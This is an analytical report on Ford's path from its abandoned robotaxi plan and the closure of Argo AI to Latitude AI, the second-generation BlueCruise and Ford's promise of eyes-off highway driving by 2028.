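# Latitude AI and Ford's plan for eyes-off driving by 2028

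## Ford's robotaxi plan and why it was abandoned, 2016 to 2022

Latitude AI is a Ford subsidiary that develops automated driving for privately owned cars. Ford launched it in March 2023. According to The Robot Report (2023), Ford staffed it with 550 former employees of Argo AI, a developer of driverless taxis that had closed in October 2022. Latitude's main project is a system that will let drivers look away from the road on the highway. Ford now promises this system for 2028.

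In 2016 Ford set out to build robotaxis, driverless vehicles that carry paying passengers, and promised them for 2021. It gave up in October 2022 without having launched a driverless service. It turned to highway driving instead for the same reasons, so the present plan depends partly on whether those reasons were good.

### Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere and in all conditions). Ford's plans concern Levels 2, 3 and 4, which differ in who must watch the road and who must act when the system reaches its limits.

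In a Level 2 car, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road for the whole trip. If roadworks close a lane and the painted lines disappear an hour into a two-hour highway trip, the driver must spot the cones and steer around them, whether or not the car gives any warning. Some Level 2 systems are hands-free, including BlueCruise, which Ford has sold since 2021 for use on approved highways. Drivers using these systems may let go of the wheel but must still watch the road.

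In a Level 3 car, the driver may read because the system does all the driving and monitors the road itself. Ford calls this eyes-off driving. The system works only within its operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its engineers designed it for. If the car reaches roadworks that fall outside those conditions, it issues a takeover request, and the driver has to stop reading and drive.

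A Level 4 car also drives itself only under certain conditions, but it needs no human as a fallback. If it cannot get through roadworks, it brings itself to safety, perhaps by taking an exit or stopping on the shoulder, even if the person inside is asleep. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ford autonomous cars could be available to the public. Eventually* quoted the SAE definition, in which the system does all the driving "even if a human driver does not respond appropriately" to a request for help. A Level 4 car, unlike a Level 3 car, can therefore do without a steering wheel.

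### The 2021 pledge

On August 16, 2016, Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, announced that Ford intended to have a Level 4 vehicle operating commercially in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service in 2021. Ford planned to build the vehicle in high volume, without a steering wheel or pedals. Ford added on its website that the vehicle would drive only within geofenced areas, which are zones with fixed boundaries.

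Ford's test fleet was small, growing in 2016 to about 30 Fusion Hybrid sedans, according to the press release reprinted in full in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016). To speed up development, Ford took stakes in Velodyne, a maker of lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser pulses), and in the mapping firm Civil Maps. It also bought SAIPS, an Israeli computer vision company, and licensed machine vision technology from Nirenberg Neuroscience.

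Private buyers would have to wait. *Ford Says It Will Have a Fully Autonomous Car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that Ford sided with Google in going directly to driverless vehicles, while other carmakers planned to add automation to ordinary cars a step at a time. Raj Nair, Ford's chief technical officer, cited the transition between the car's control and the driver's as a reason for skipping Level 3 in particular. In the roadworks example, this is when someone absorbed in a book has to take charge of a moving car. Ford's 2016 plan was to avoid this transition entirely, but Latitude has to build a car that includes it.

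### Argo AI and the money behind it

Six months later, on February 10, 2017, Ford (2017) announced that it would invest $1 billion over five years in Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up. Argo's founders, Bryan Salesky and Peter Rander, had held senior posts on the self-driving teams at Google and Uber, respectively. Argo would write the self-driving software, which Ford called the virtual driver system, and the Ford engineers already working on it would join Argo's team. Ford kept responsibility for the vehicle, systems integration and manufacturing. It became Argo's majority owner but gave it substantial independence, and it repeated its 2021 target date.

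Fields had left by May 2017. His replacement, Jim Hackett, who had headed Ford's self-driving unit, put the plans under review. *Ford CEO Hackett Sets Aside 2021 Autonomous Vehicle Deadline* (Meyer, 2017) described the review that August. Despite the headline, Ford was still planning in early 2020 to launch in 2021.

Volkswagen became Argo's second backer on July 12, 2019. Its investment, usually reported as $2.6 billion, consisted of $1 billion in funding and a Munich subsidiary, Autonomous Intelligent Driving, which the two carmakers valued at $1.6 billion (Ford and Volkswagen, 2019). Volkswagen also agreed to pay Ford $500 million for Argo shares over three years. Ford would invest the remaining $600 million of its original commitment, bringing the new cash for Argo to $1.6 billion. The two carmakers would hold equal stakes in Argo, which the deal valued at more than $7 billion.

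The deal took almost a year to close. Fortune (2020) reported its completion in early June 2020, by which time Argo expected to have more than 1,000 employees. The closing gave Ford a $3.5 billion gain on its Argo investment in the second quarter of 2020, as WardsAuto (2020) noted, while Ford's total net profit for the quarter was $1.1 billion.

### Postponement and the tests in Miami and Austin

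On April 28, 2020, Ford postponed its commercial self-driving service by a year, to 2022. It blamed the pandemic and wanted time to learn whether people would still be willing to share vehicles, and whether they would now want goods delivered instead. Axios' *Ford's big year upended by coronavirus* (2020) listed Miami, Washington and Austin as the planned launch cities and added that Argo was continuing to work on the technology in the meantime. Ford was also short of money. It had just lost $2 billion in a quarter, and its mobility segment, which included self-driving, accounted for $368 million of losses, according to Fox Business' *Ford delays autonomous vehicle service to 2022*.

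Ford did not cite any technical difficulty, and a year later it still expected to meet the new date. The Los Angeles Times' *Could the ‘Pittsburgh left’ help Argo AI win the self-driving car race?* (2021) reported in July that Ford would begin deploying robotaxis in 2022, probably in Miami or Austin or both. Argo was testing in seven cities at the time. Ford and Volkswagen had together put nearly $4 billion in cash and intellectual property into Argo.

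Argo AI (2022) announced on May 17 that it had begun driverless operations in Miami and Austin, and Salesky called it the first company to do so in two major American cities. Removing the safety driver was a real technical step, since a Level 4 system without one has nobody to correct its mistakes. But the operation was still a trial. The cars ran only in daylight and during business hours, and they carried Argo employees, who hailed them through a test app (Hope, 2022, *Argo AI to Run Driverless Robotaxis in Austin and Miami*). They were Ford Escapes, an ordinary production model, rather than the purpose-built vehicle without pedals that Fields had described.

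Argo's services with the ride-hailing company Lyft and the retailer Walmart still had backup drivers in Miami and Austin, according to ABC 17 News' *Argo touts driverless operations in Miami and Austin, Texas*. Claims Journal (2022) reported that commercial use without backup drivers would follow, but gave no date.

### The closure

Five months later Ford shut Argo down. On October 26, 2022, Ford reported a third-quarter net loss of $827 million, largely because of a $2.7 billion pre-tax write-down of its Argo stake. The write-down involved no new spending. Without it Ford had a respectable quarter, with adjusted earnings before interest and tax of $1.8 billion.

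Ford's actual loss on Argo is hard to determine from the $2.7 billion charge it took in 2022. Its $3.5 billion gain in 2020 was larger than that charge, so much of what Ford wrote off was probably value that the Volkswagen deal had earlier put on its books. CBS News' *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss* gave a second figure, a cash investment of about $500 million. That would fit the 2019 terms, with $1 billion paid in, less the $500 million that Volkswagen was to pay Ford for shares.

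Jim Farley, who had succeeded Hackett as chief executive, explained the decision to investors the same day. The record of the call, Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022), is the best source for Ford's reasoning because analysts pressed the executives on it. The executives made two separate claims, one about technology and one about money.

Ford claimed that Level 4 technology remained far off. Farley said deploying it broadly was perhaps the toughest technical problem of the time. It still needed sensors that were both reliable and cheap, software that could run on a small computer without draining an electric car's battery, and neural networks that could drive more safely than a person in complicated city traffic. Doug Field, who led Ford's technology development, said building a robotaxi for a dense city was "harder than putting a man on the moon" (Naughton and Raymunt,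 2022, *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*).

Ford's commercial argument did not depend on its technical one. Farley said the industry had put more than $100 billion into Level 4, but "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale." Even with working software, an operator would need depots, detailed maps of every service area, a large fleet of its own, and a second fleet with human drivers for days when bad weather kept the driverless cars off the road. John Lawler, the chief financial officer, said a meaningful business was more than five years away. Ford had $32 billion in cash, and Lawler said it was not short of capital. It expected a quicker return from Levels 2 and 3, which it could sell to far more customers as a continuing source of revenue.

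Outside investors had reached a similar view. Argo had counted on raising money from the public markets, and Farley conceded that this had become much harder. Shares in Aurora, another self-driving developer, had fallen about 80% that year. Volkswagen left too, and people familiar with the matter told Naughton and Raymunt that it did so because of Ford's decision.

Farley also argued in a written statement that "we won't necessarily have to create that technology ourselves", which implies that someone else would build Level 4 and that Ford could buy it or partner with its maker. An analyst on the call asked whether a sceptic would see Ford as giving up. Field replied that talent was the scarce resource and that Ford wanted Argo's engineers to work on Level 3.

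With Level 3, Ford had to manage how customers move in and out of automated driving, which Field acknowledged to the analysts is "a problem that actually doesn't exist in L4". Nair had cited the same problem in 2016 as a reason to avoid Level 3, but Field presented it as an opportunity to create an experience unique to Ford. No one on the call explained why the handover had become safer or easier since 2016, but Ford's view of the alternative, Level 4, had changed. Farley was optimistic about timing and tied the arrival of Level 3 to a new line-up of electric vehicles due between 2023 and 2025.

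### The decision seen from 2026

Farley was still defending the choice at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2025, where he called high-speed, eyes-off driving a "cooler problem" than full autonomy in a city: "Push a button and read a book in your car." This argument is weaker than the one from 2022, since an appealing problem may be just as hard. Mathews (2025), in *Ford CEO Jim Farley says Waymo’s approach to self-driving makes more sense*, added that Ford no longer intended to build a Level 4 system and would work with companies that had one. Farley also called lidar "mission critical". In 2022 Field had complained that the laser and radar sensors on driverless cars could not be made in high volume at an affordable price. A Level 3 car for private buyers that relies on lidar also needs its sensors to be affordable.

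Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offers the best check on the technical claim. Its cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but the gap is wide and the mileage is large.

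On this evidence, Ford was too pessimistic about the technology. Robotaxis that can handle a dense city, which Field compared to a moon landing, are now a routine service. Waymo already had driverless cars in San Francisco and Phoenix in May 2022, before Ford made its decision. Ford could fairly reply that the breakthroughs it was waiting for came later, and to Waymo rather than Argo. Farley's narrower point, that broad deployment would take a long time, has held up better.

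Highways have proved a problem for Waymo. Fortune reported that California barred the company from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, then suspended driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but continued its city service. For a time, the leading Level 4 company therefore offered driverless rides only on the city streets that Ford had thought too difficult, and not on the highways that Ford had chosen instead. A Level 3 car, unlike Waymo's, can hand control to a driver at roadworks, but only if it recognises the roadworks first.

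Waymo's half a million rides a week do not, however, refute the claim about profit. At an average fare of $20, a figure chosen for illustration, Waymo would take in about $520 million a year before paying for cars, depots, maps and staff. General Motors had expected $1 billion in revenue in 2025 from Cruise, its own robotaxi company, and Lienert and White (2022) contrasted General Motors' decision to invest more in Cruise with Ford's retreat. In December 2024 General Motors also stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and resources needed to scale up the business.

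Waymo's margins are hard to judge from outside because Alphabet has long reported them together with those of unrelated ventures. Tesla's Elon Musk claimed in April 2025 that a Tesla probably cost a quarter or a fifth as much as one of Waymo's cars. That is a rival's estimate, but it points to the same expense that worried Ford. Lawler's forecast of more than five years runs to at least late 2027, so it has not yet failed. Ford's commercial case for leaving robotaxis remains reasonable, though its technical case looks weak. Only the commercial case gave Ford a reason to prefer Level 3, which it could sell with every car, over a taxi fleet it would have to own and run.

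## Latitude AI and the first target date, 2023 to 2025

Ford founded Latitude AI on March 2, 2023. Unlike Argo, which Ford had shared with Volkswagen, Latitude belongs to Ford alone. Ford (2023) said the new company would focus first on a hands-free, eyes-off system that would take over driving in traffic jams and on long stretches of highway. Ford wanted the system in millions of vehicles but gave no target date in the founding statement.

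The roughly 550 recruits from Argo had worked in machine learning and robotics, cloud platforms, mapping, sensors and computing, test operations, and safety engineering. They numbered at most about half the workforce that Argo had expected to have in 2020. Sammy Omari became Latitude's chief executive while continuing to run driver assistance at Ford, so he is responsible for both the BlueCruise system that Ford sells today and the eyes-off system it has promised. Peter Carr became chief technology officer, in charge of product and technical development, and David Gollob became president, in charge of business operations.

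Omari and Carr still held their posts in December 2026, when Lichtenberg interviewed them for *‘The price is really the point’* (2026). Built In's undated company profile, *Latitude AI*, lists a workforce of 431, about a fifth below the founding figure. That number may be out of date, as numbers on job sites often are, and it may leave out the contractors Latitude also hires.

Latitude has its headquarters in Pittsburgh, as Argo did, and engineering centres in Dearborn, Michigan, and Palo Alto, California. It also took on a highway-speed test track in Greenville, South Carolina, where Argo had begun a $2.6 million project in 2022. Argo wanted its robotaxis to reach airports and warehouses outside the cities, so some highway work predates Ford's change of plan. The Greenville site has a one-mile straight on which cars can reach 70 miles an hour, according to Norton (2022). That is long enough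 to test emergency braking, but long highway trips have to be tested on public roads, where Latitude's test drivers make runs of 300 to 400 miles.

### From a robotaxi to a car for private buyers

Argo's engineers had worked on driverless cars, but at Latitude they had to design for cars that people would buy and drive. Greydon Foil, who had led Argo's prediction team and now led Latitude's work on how the car behaves, spoke about the change at a conference of the engineering society IEEE in June 2023. The abstract of his talk, *L4 to L3*, presents the Level 3 project as a way to apply lessons from Level 4 fleets.

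Prediction software, Foil's speciality, is a good example of what carries over, because robotaxis and private cars on the highway both need to estimate where other road users will be over the next few seconds. If a truck drifts towards the lane line, the software must predict whether it is about to merge, and the car must then brake or hold its speed.

Testing methods carry over too. Latitude tests its software in vehicles, on the bench, in simulation and through resimulation, according to its *Integration & Test Engineer II* job advert. Resimulation feeds sensor recordings from real drives into new software. If a test car brakes late for a stopped truck, engineers can change the code and replay the recording to see whether the new version brakes sooner, without putting anyone at risk. If the new version would have changed lanes instead, however, the recording no longer matches what the sensors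 would have recorded, and the engineers need a full simulation.

Argo's mapping experience is also useful, because Farley expected the eyes-off system to work only on roads that Ford had certified in advance. But a robotaxi company maps a few cities in great detail, while Ford would have to keep its maps up to date with roadworks and new junctions on highways across the country.

Speed changes the engineering most. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that can stop in 30 feet from 25 miles an hour needs about 300 feet from 80. Its sensors have to recognise a stopped vehicle or a fallen ladder from much farther away, and small errors in judging how far away it is matter more. But highways have far fewer surprises. Doug Field called downtown streets, with their pedestrians, stop signs and double-parked cars, "the hardest possible place to get L3 up and going."

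A robotaxi also earns fares for much of the day, which can pay for expensive sensors. A private car is parked most of the time, and its buyer pays for the hardware up front or through a subscription. BlueCruise costs $495 a year. At that price, if the extra equipment cost $2,000 (an illustrative figure), one customer would have to subscribe for about four years to cover it, leaving nothing for Ford's other expenses.

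Ford also has to fit the sensors into a vehicle that looks good to buyers, whereas a robotaxi can carry a rack of them on its roof. Cooling is another constraint. Omari told Lichtenberg that liquid cooling for a driving computer can require "a pretty substantial tear-up of the vehicle", so Latitude designed its newest computer to use air cooling in models that have no liquid system it can share.

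Robotaxis also return to a depot, where staff can clean the sensors and check their alignment. A private owner may leave road salt on a camera for a week, so the car has to detect the problem itself and keep eyes-off driving from turning on. Finally, Latitude has to design how the car asks the driver to take back control and how it checks that the driver is fit to do so.

### The dates Ford gave

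Ford set no launch date in 2023, when the technology was still at an early stage. Farley described its benefit to customers in an interview with Fox News around the time Latitude was founded. He imagined commuters going to sleep in their cars on a sunny day, which would require Level 4. He also called lidar "critical" to making the system safer than a human driver, although Hawkins pointed out in *Ford is creating a new division to lead its partial autonomy* that Ford had not yet announced any car with lidar.

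Ford set no target date for Level 3 that year. At an investor event on May 22, Field said the company would not deliver it by 2025, calling that goal "just too ambitious", and declined to give a new date. Seven months earlier, Farley had linked Level 3 to electric vehicles due between 2023 and 2025, so expectations had slipped even before Ford named a year. Hawkins reported in *Ford’s Level 3 driver-assist feature won’t be able to handle busy city* that the system would appear first on Ford's next generation of electric vehicles.

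In an interview with Bloomberg TV on May 31, 2024, Farley said he expected Ford to offer eyes-off highway driving in 2026, which could have made it the first mass-market brand to do so. "We can do it now pretty regularly with a prototype," he said, but Ford still had to do it cost-effectively. According to Bloomberg's full account, carried by The Star as *Ford says drivers will be able to take their eyes off*, Farley spoke of speeds up to 80 miles an hour, about twice the limit of the system Mercedes-Benz then offered in the United States. But he expected Ford's system to work only on sunny days, because heavy rain made driving at that speed difficult.

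Farley named cost as the remaining obstacle, but a prototype that worked "pretty regularly" was not necessarily reliable enough to sell. With an engineer watching the road, a prototype can fail once a day and still be useful for research. A customer on a conference call, Farley's own example, needs a car that almost never fails without warning. Electrek noted in *CEO says Ford is ‘getting close’ to Level 3 autonomous driving* that Farley also gave no details of the method or the sensors. Without knowing whether the prototype used lidar, outsiders could not judge how much further Ford had to cut costs.

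By August 2025 Farley had changed his tone. He told the journalist Joanna Stern that month, in an interview for the podcast Decoder (*Ford CEO Jim Farley on China, tariffs, and the quest*), that Ford's priority was "to not be the first one" with eyes-off highway driving, but to have the best, most reliable and safest system. The remarks drew attention in October. In *Ford CEO Jim Farley Says Blue Oval Won’t Be First*, Foote compared them with the previous year's forecast and concluded that Level 3 did not look close.

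In the same interview, Farley pictured a driver watching a film at 80 miles an hour on Interstate 5 "in three or four years", which points to 2028 or 2029. He also said that Ford would launch its new electric platform with simple automation, such as basic hands-off highway driving, and add more once it had verified those features. He admitted that this was stressful for the sales team, who did not know what they would be selling in a year and a half.

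Ford made the delay official in January 2026, when it announced its first eyes-off system for 2028, Claims Journal reported in *Ford Will Offer Its First Eyes-Off Driver-Assistance System in 2028* (2026). Farley had originally named 2026. On December 3 of that year, Ford presented the second-generation BlueCruise, the first product built on Latitude's own hardware and software. It is still a Level 2 system. It will go on sale in the fall of 2027 with the Fathom pickup, according to Levin in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*.

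The 2026 forecast was therefore wrong by more than a few months. By its own estimates, Ford was no closer to launching eyes-off driving in January 2026 than it had been 20 months earlier. In May 2024 it expected a launch in about two years, in August 2025 in three or four years, and in January 2026 in at least two.

Latitude AI's job adverts changed along with the plan. In 2025, its *Senior Technical Program Manager* advert described a company developing a hands-free, eyes-off system. By mid-2026, its *Mission Operator* advert referred more loosely to automated driving technologies, "including L3". In a later version of that advert, Latitude promised a hands-free platform for 2027 and left eyes-off driving out of the opening description. The change fits the order in which Ford now expects to release its products, though the wording of job adverts is a poor guide to an engineering plan.

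### Why the forecast failed

In August 2025, Farley said he preferred quality to speed but did not explain the delay. Possible causes have to be inferred from the rest of the record, and some fit the dates better than others.

As part of its retreat from large electric vehicles, Ford ended production of the electric F-150 Lightning in December 2025, announced $19.5 billion in charges, and decided that a Tennessee plant intended for electric vehicles would build other trucks instead, as Fortune (2025) reported. The December decision came too late to explain why the 2026 target had already slipped by August, when Farley was talking about three or four more years. It may have affected the choice of 2028, though that is conjecture.

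The timing of the new electric platform is a better explanation. Field had said in 2023 that Level 3 would come first on next-generation electric vehicles. By August 2025, the first vehicle on the Universal EV platform was due in 2027. If Ford still planned to start with those vehicles, it had no suitable car for launching an eyes-off system in 2026, however good the software was. This explanation is inferred from two Ford statements. It would account for at least a year of the delay, but not all of it, because the Fathom will arrive in 2027 without eyes-off driving.

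Ford also cancelled a major software project, FNV4 (short for "fully networked vehicle"), in the spring of 2025 because of rising costs and delays, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *Ford cancels project to develop Tesla-like electronic brain* (2025). FNV4 was meant to replace about 150 electronic modules, each with its own supplier's code, with a few computers that reported to a central one. Reuters did not report that Ford's eyes-off system depended on FNV4, though it plausibly could have, since such a system has to coordinate steering, brakes and displays and receive frequent updates. The article mentioned assisted driving only as one of the features that such an architecture can help a carmaker sell. A separate Ford team in California continued to develop an advanced architecture along with the company's affordable electric vehicles.

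FNV4 is a useful check on Ford's forecasts. In September 2024, Farley told Reuters that FNV4 was on track and that a prototype had impressed him. Ford cancelled the project about seven months later. Farley's confidence in the eyes-off prototype that May rested on similar grounds, so it was weak evidence that Ford would meet its target date.

Cost is the explanation with the most direct support, because Farley named it as the obstacle before the forecast failed. Latitude's later work fits this explanation. Carr told Lichtenberg that the team had rethought its sensors from scratch and worked with suppliers to bring prices down, and that "we knew it was a tall order going in." Carr was describing the supervised Level 2 system. Lowering the cost of a Level 3 system would presumably take more effort, because it must also meet the demands of eyes-off driving.

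Yet cost alone should not have prevented a small launch. Ford introduced BlueCruise in 2021 on essentially two vehicles, the Mustang Mach-E and an expensive version of the F-150, and added other models later. It could have sold eyes-off driving the same way, at a high price and in small numbers. Perhaps Ford rejected this because it wanted a system for millions of buyers, as it had said at Latitude's founding. Or perhaps the system was not yet reliable enough to sell at any price. Farley never said how often the 2024 prototype needed an engineer's help, which would be the most useful figure for explaining why Ford held back.

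## The 2028 target and the system Ford has shown, 2026

Ford set its new date on January 7, 2026, at CES, the annual technology show in Las Vegas. Doug Field appeared on stage with Sammy Omari and two other Ford executives, and Ford (2026) published a post under Field's name the same day. Most of the post was about an AI assistant, cheaper electronics and the hands-free system due in 2027. Field mentioned the eyes-off system in one sentence, writing that "L3 eyes-off driving will be road ready in 2028." That is two years later than the date Farley first gave and the same year General Motors has given for its own system.

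Field tied the date to the Universal EV platform, a low-cost design for a family of electric vehicles. Its body has three large cast parts instead of the hundreds of separate pieces in an ordinary car, according to Kelley Blue Book. Field said Latitude's new hardware and software would arrive on this platform in 2027, and that eyes-off driving would build on "this same flexible foundation."

Field also said that by designing its driver assistance in-house, Ford could get significantly more capability at a 30% lower cost than if it bought the system from outside suppliers. Outsiders cannot check this comparison, because Ford did not buy a supplier's system and Field did not say what one would have cost. The figure also describes driver assistance in general, so it cannot be used to estimate the cost of a Level 3 system, which needs more equipment.

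Field also wrote that Ford had cut the size of its "vehicle brain" "nearly in half" while making it much faster. This single module runs driver assistance, infotainment, audio and networking. Combining these jobs saves money and wiring, but a fault in the shared computer could disable several systems at once while the driver is looking away from the road. A Level 3 car needs some way to keep steering and braking after such a fault, and Field did not describe one.

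### What "road ready" leaves open

"Road ready" could mean that customers will be able to buy the system in 2028, that regulators will have cleared it by then, or only that Ford's engineers will have finished it. In the last case, Ford could keep its promise before any customer had used the system.

The regulatory clearance Ford needs would depend on where it offers the system. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so federal regulators do not approve new cars before they go on sale, but California requires a permit before a company can offer Level 3 driving to the public. European countries require approval in advance. BlueCruise works in 18 of them, and Field did not say whether the 2028 date applied there.

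Reporters mostly took Field to mean that the system would launch in 2028. InsideEVs (2026) wrote that it would arrive that year, and TTNews' *Ford Hints at Robotaxis With Plans for Eyes-Off-Road Tech* reported that Ford would launch it then. Field's sentence supports this reading, because he went on to promise an experience "available for the many". Still, Ford had already missed one date, and it chose a loose phrase. Even a launch in December 2028, on one version of one vehicle, would satisfy the most natural reading.

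Field did not say which roads the system would work on, its top speed, its weather limits or its price. Speed may matter most to buyers. F-150 owners drove 118 million hands-free miles with BlueCruise in 1.6 million hours in 2025, Omari wrote on Ford's website. That is an average of about 74 miles an hour, so these drivers use the system mainly on open highways. An eyes-off system that worked only in slow traffic would be of little use to them.

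Field did not mention lidar either. S&P Global's *Ford plans to introduce eyes-off Level 3 driver-assistance by 2028* (2026) reported five days later that the system would use it, which would fit Farley's earlier remarks that lidar was critical. But Ford's announcement does not support the report, so the choice of sensors, and therefore the likely cost, remains open.

TTNews reported that, according to a top executive, the 2028 technology could lead Ford back into the robotaxi business, which it had left in 2022. Farley had said only seven months earlier that Ford would work with other companies on Level 4. A Level 3 system that Ford could extend to robotaxis would be worth more to the company, but in a robotaxi it would have to work without the human fallback that Level 3 allows.

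### Field's departure

In April 2026, three months after setting the date, Ford announced that Field was leaving. In a reorganisation, Ford moved the work under Kumar Galhotra, who had become its chief operating officer in 2023.

Field had been involved in the plan from the closure of Argo to the 2028 promise, which he made himself. His departure means someone else will have to meet the date he chose. That is a reason for some caution, because a new leader can more easily revise a promise that someone else made. But his departure is weak evidence of technical trouble, because Omari and Carr both stayed at Latitude, and the first product of their work was ready to announce by the end of the year.

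### The Fathom and what hands-free driving will cost

That product is the second-generation BlueCruise, which Ford presented on December 3, 2026. It will appear first on the Fathom, a midsize electric pickup and the first vehicle on the Universal EV platform. Perez reported in *Ford's $29,000 Fathom Will Have Hands-Free Driving* that the truck starts at $28,350, or $29,945 with the delivery charge. Ford plans to take preorders early in 2027 and deliver the first trucks later that year.

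Golson (2026) confirmed in *Even The Cheapest Ford Fathom Will Have The Hardware For Level 2* that every Fathom, including the cheapest version, will have the necessary hardware. Omari told Lichtenberg that buyers spending around $30,000 "usually get very little to no autonomy." General Motors already sells an alternative, the Chevrolet Bolt with the hands-free system Super Cruise, for $35,655 and calls it the most affordable car in America with hands-free driving.

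Ford has not announced what Fathom owners will pay to switch the system on. Today's BlueCruise costs $49.99 a month, $495 a year or $2,495 as a single payment after a free trial, according to Levin. If Ford kept the single-payment price, a Fathom with permanent hands-free driving would cost $32,440 including delivery, still about $3,200 below the Bolt. Levin expects the system to cost extra, but Perez reported that Ford was still deciding whether to charge a subscription or include it in the price of the truck.

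The decision is harder because the hardware is standard. Ford has to pay for the cameras, radar and computer in every truck, but under a subscription it would earn money only from the owners who sign up. If the equipment cost $600 a truck and one owner in five subscribed (both figures are invented for illustration), each subscriber would have to cover $3,000 of hardware, more than the current one-time price. In practice the amount would be lower, because the same cameras and radar can also support ordinary safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Ford would also benefit from having identical sensors across a large fleet if it could collect data from every truck, including those whose owners didn't subscribe.

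### What the second generation adds

Current BlueCruise can follow a lane, keep pace with traffic and pass a slower car, but the driver has to steer through the interchange when the route switches highways. The new system will handle interchanges too. The driver sets a destination in the truck's built-in Apple Maps, and the truck is designed to follow the route from on-ramp to off-ramp, changing lanes, merging and taking the correct branch where the road splits. It will work only under the driver's supervision, on divided highways that Ford has qualified for it.

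These manoeuvres are harder than keeping a lane because they depend more on other people. To merge onto a busy highway, the system has to match the speed of traffic, find a gap and judge whether the driver behind will let the truck in, all within a few hundred yards. An eyes-off system that covered the same stretch of road would have to make these judgements without a driver checking them, so the second generation gives Latitude useful practice. Ford could instead leave ramps out of its eyes-off operating conditions and ask the driver to take over before each one.

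Latitude developed the hardware and software together. It designed the chips with semiconductor companies and worked with suppliers on parts such as sensors and camera lenses. Omari credited this joint design with bringing the cost low enough for the Fathom. Because the computer uses little energy, it gives off less heat, and air can cool it in other models. The Fathom will use liquid cooling because it already has a liquid system for its battery.

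Omari said Latitude was already testing production-intent systems on public roads, including in camouflaged Fathom prototypes. This is firmer evidence than Farley's description of the 2024 eyes-off prototype, because production-intent parts are close to what customers will receive. But it only covers the supervised system; Ford did not report comparable tests of eyes-off driving on the Fathom.

### How the truck is meant to learn

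The software uses what Ford calls a large driving model, a neural network trained on recordings of real driving, much as a chatbot's model is trained on text. Ford has given few details about it. 中财网's *福特2.8万电动皮卡自研AI驾驶系统 成本降30%普及高端辅助* (2026), a brief from a Chinese financial news site, reported that the model learns from a large amount of anonymised road data to predict road conditions and what other drivers will do.

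Models of this kind generally learn by prediction. Engineers might take a recording in which a van edges towards the truck's lane, give the model the first few seconds, and compare its prediction of what comes next with what the van did. Training adjusts the network to reduce the error and repeats this over a vast number of recordings. Programmers therefore do not have to write a separate rule for every way a van can change lanes. However, they cannot easily predict how the network will behave in situations unlike those in the recordings, where a Level 3 system must still be dependable.

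Training takes a lot of computing, and Golson reported that Ford now has its own data centres. It also takes data, which Ford hopes to collect from its customers. Omari has described the process as a continuous learning loop. Ford collects data from cars whose owners have agreed to share it, uses it to develop new software, and sends that software out as an update. A driver who grabs the wheel in an awkward merge gives the engineers a useful example, though they still have to work out whether the system made a mistake or the driver was nervous.

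Ford's current system makes this difficult. Farley has called it largely supplier-based, and Omari told reporters that such systems combine several suppliers' modules, leaving the carmaker with "very limited access to the actual data." A camera module might, for example, report a car 60 yards ahead without passing on the image it used. If the object was really a trailer carrying a car, Ford's engineers would have the wrong result but no image with which to retrain the software, and they might have to wait for the supplier to fix the fault.

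Omari's account of the current system complicates this argument. In the post on Ford's website about F-150 drivers, he wrote that large-scale data from existing BlueCruise vehicles "translates directly into new versions of software." Both statements can be true, because limited access still provides some data. But Ford cannot fully claim both that it already learns a great deal from its existing fleet and that it needs the new hardware to learn properly. The second claim matters more for eyes-off driving, because Latitude needs the raw sensor data from rare failures.

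On that view, the fleet that matters does not exist yet. The first Fathoms go on sale in the fall of 2027, leaving at most about 15 months before the end of 2028. De Lombaerde (2026) reported in *Ford Execs Stick to 2029 EV Breakeven Target* that Ford expects revenue from its new investments to ramp up in early 2028, so few trucks will be on the road at first. If 50,000 Fathoms each covered 1,000 hands-free miles by the time Ford had to approve an eyes-off system (again, invented figures), they would supply 50 million miles. That is plenty for finding common faults, such as mishandling a confusing type of junction, but too little to measure the rarest and worst ones, since deaths on American roads occur only about once in 100 million miles. Latitude would have to rely on simulation and its own test drivers for much of the evidence that the system is safe.

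### Omari's case for gradual steps

Omari defends the slow approach mainly by pointing to Ford's customers. He told Lichtenberg that the average buyer of a Ford truck is 55, while the average person choosing a car in China is under 40. He thinks older buyers are slower to give up control of the car, so Ford should let them get used to automation one step at a time. Asked for a source, Ford cited a 2023 Cox Automotive study that put the average age of all American new-vehicle buyers at 52. That figure is close to Omari's but isn't specific to Ford truck buyers, and it does not show that age makes people cautious.

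Omari also said Ford was happy with how many customers had taken up BlueCruise. They have driven more than a billion hands-free miles with it since 2021. Field put the number of equipped vehicles at 1.2 million in January 2026, which works out to roughly 830 miles per vehicle, or about 11 hours at the F-150 drivers' average speed. This estimate is crude, since some vehicles were new and many owners probably let the free trial lapse, but it suggests that a typical owner has used the system very little.

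Low use can support Omari's case. If customers hardly use hands-free driving, a cheaper and more capable version may do more for them than an expensive eyes-off one. But then it is unclear who will buy eyes-off driving in 2028. Drivers may instead see little point in paying for hands-free driving if they still have to watch the road. In that case they are waiting for Level 3, and a long series of supervised versions will not persuade them.

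Ford can add one type of road at a time and watch how drivers cope, but it cannot introduce Level 3 gradually, because responsibility for watching the road passes from the driver to the car all at once. If the truck performs very well during a year of supervised driving, owners may stop paying attention before Ford has told them they can.

### From the Fathom to Level 3

Ford plans to extend the system to other types of road after the launch, and to point-to-point driving in the next few years. The truck would drive from the owner's home to the destination, through traffic lights and four-way stops, as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) already aims to do. The system would work in many more places but would remain Level 2.

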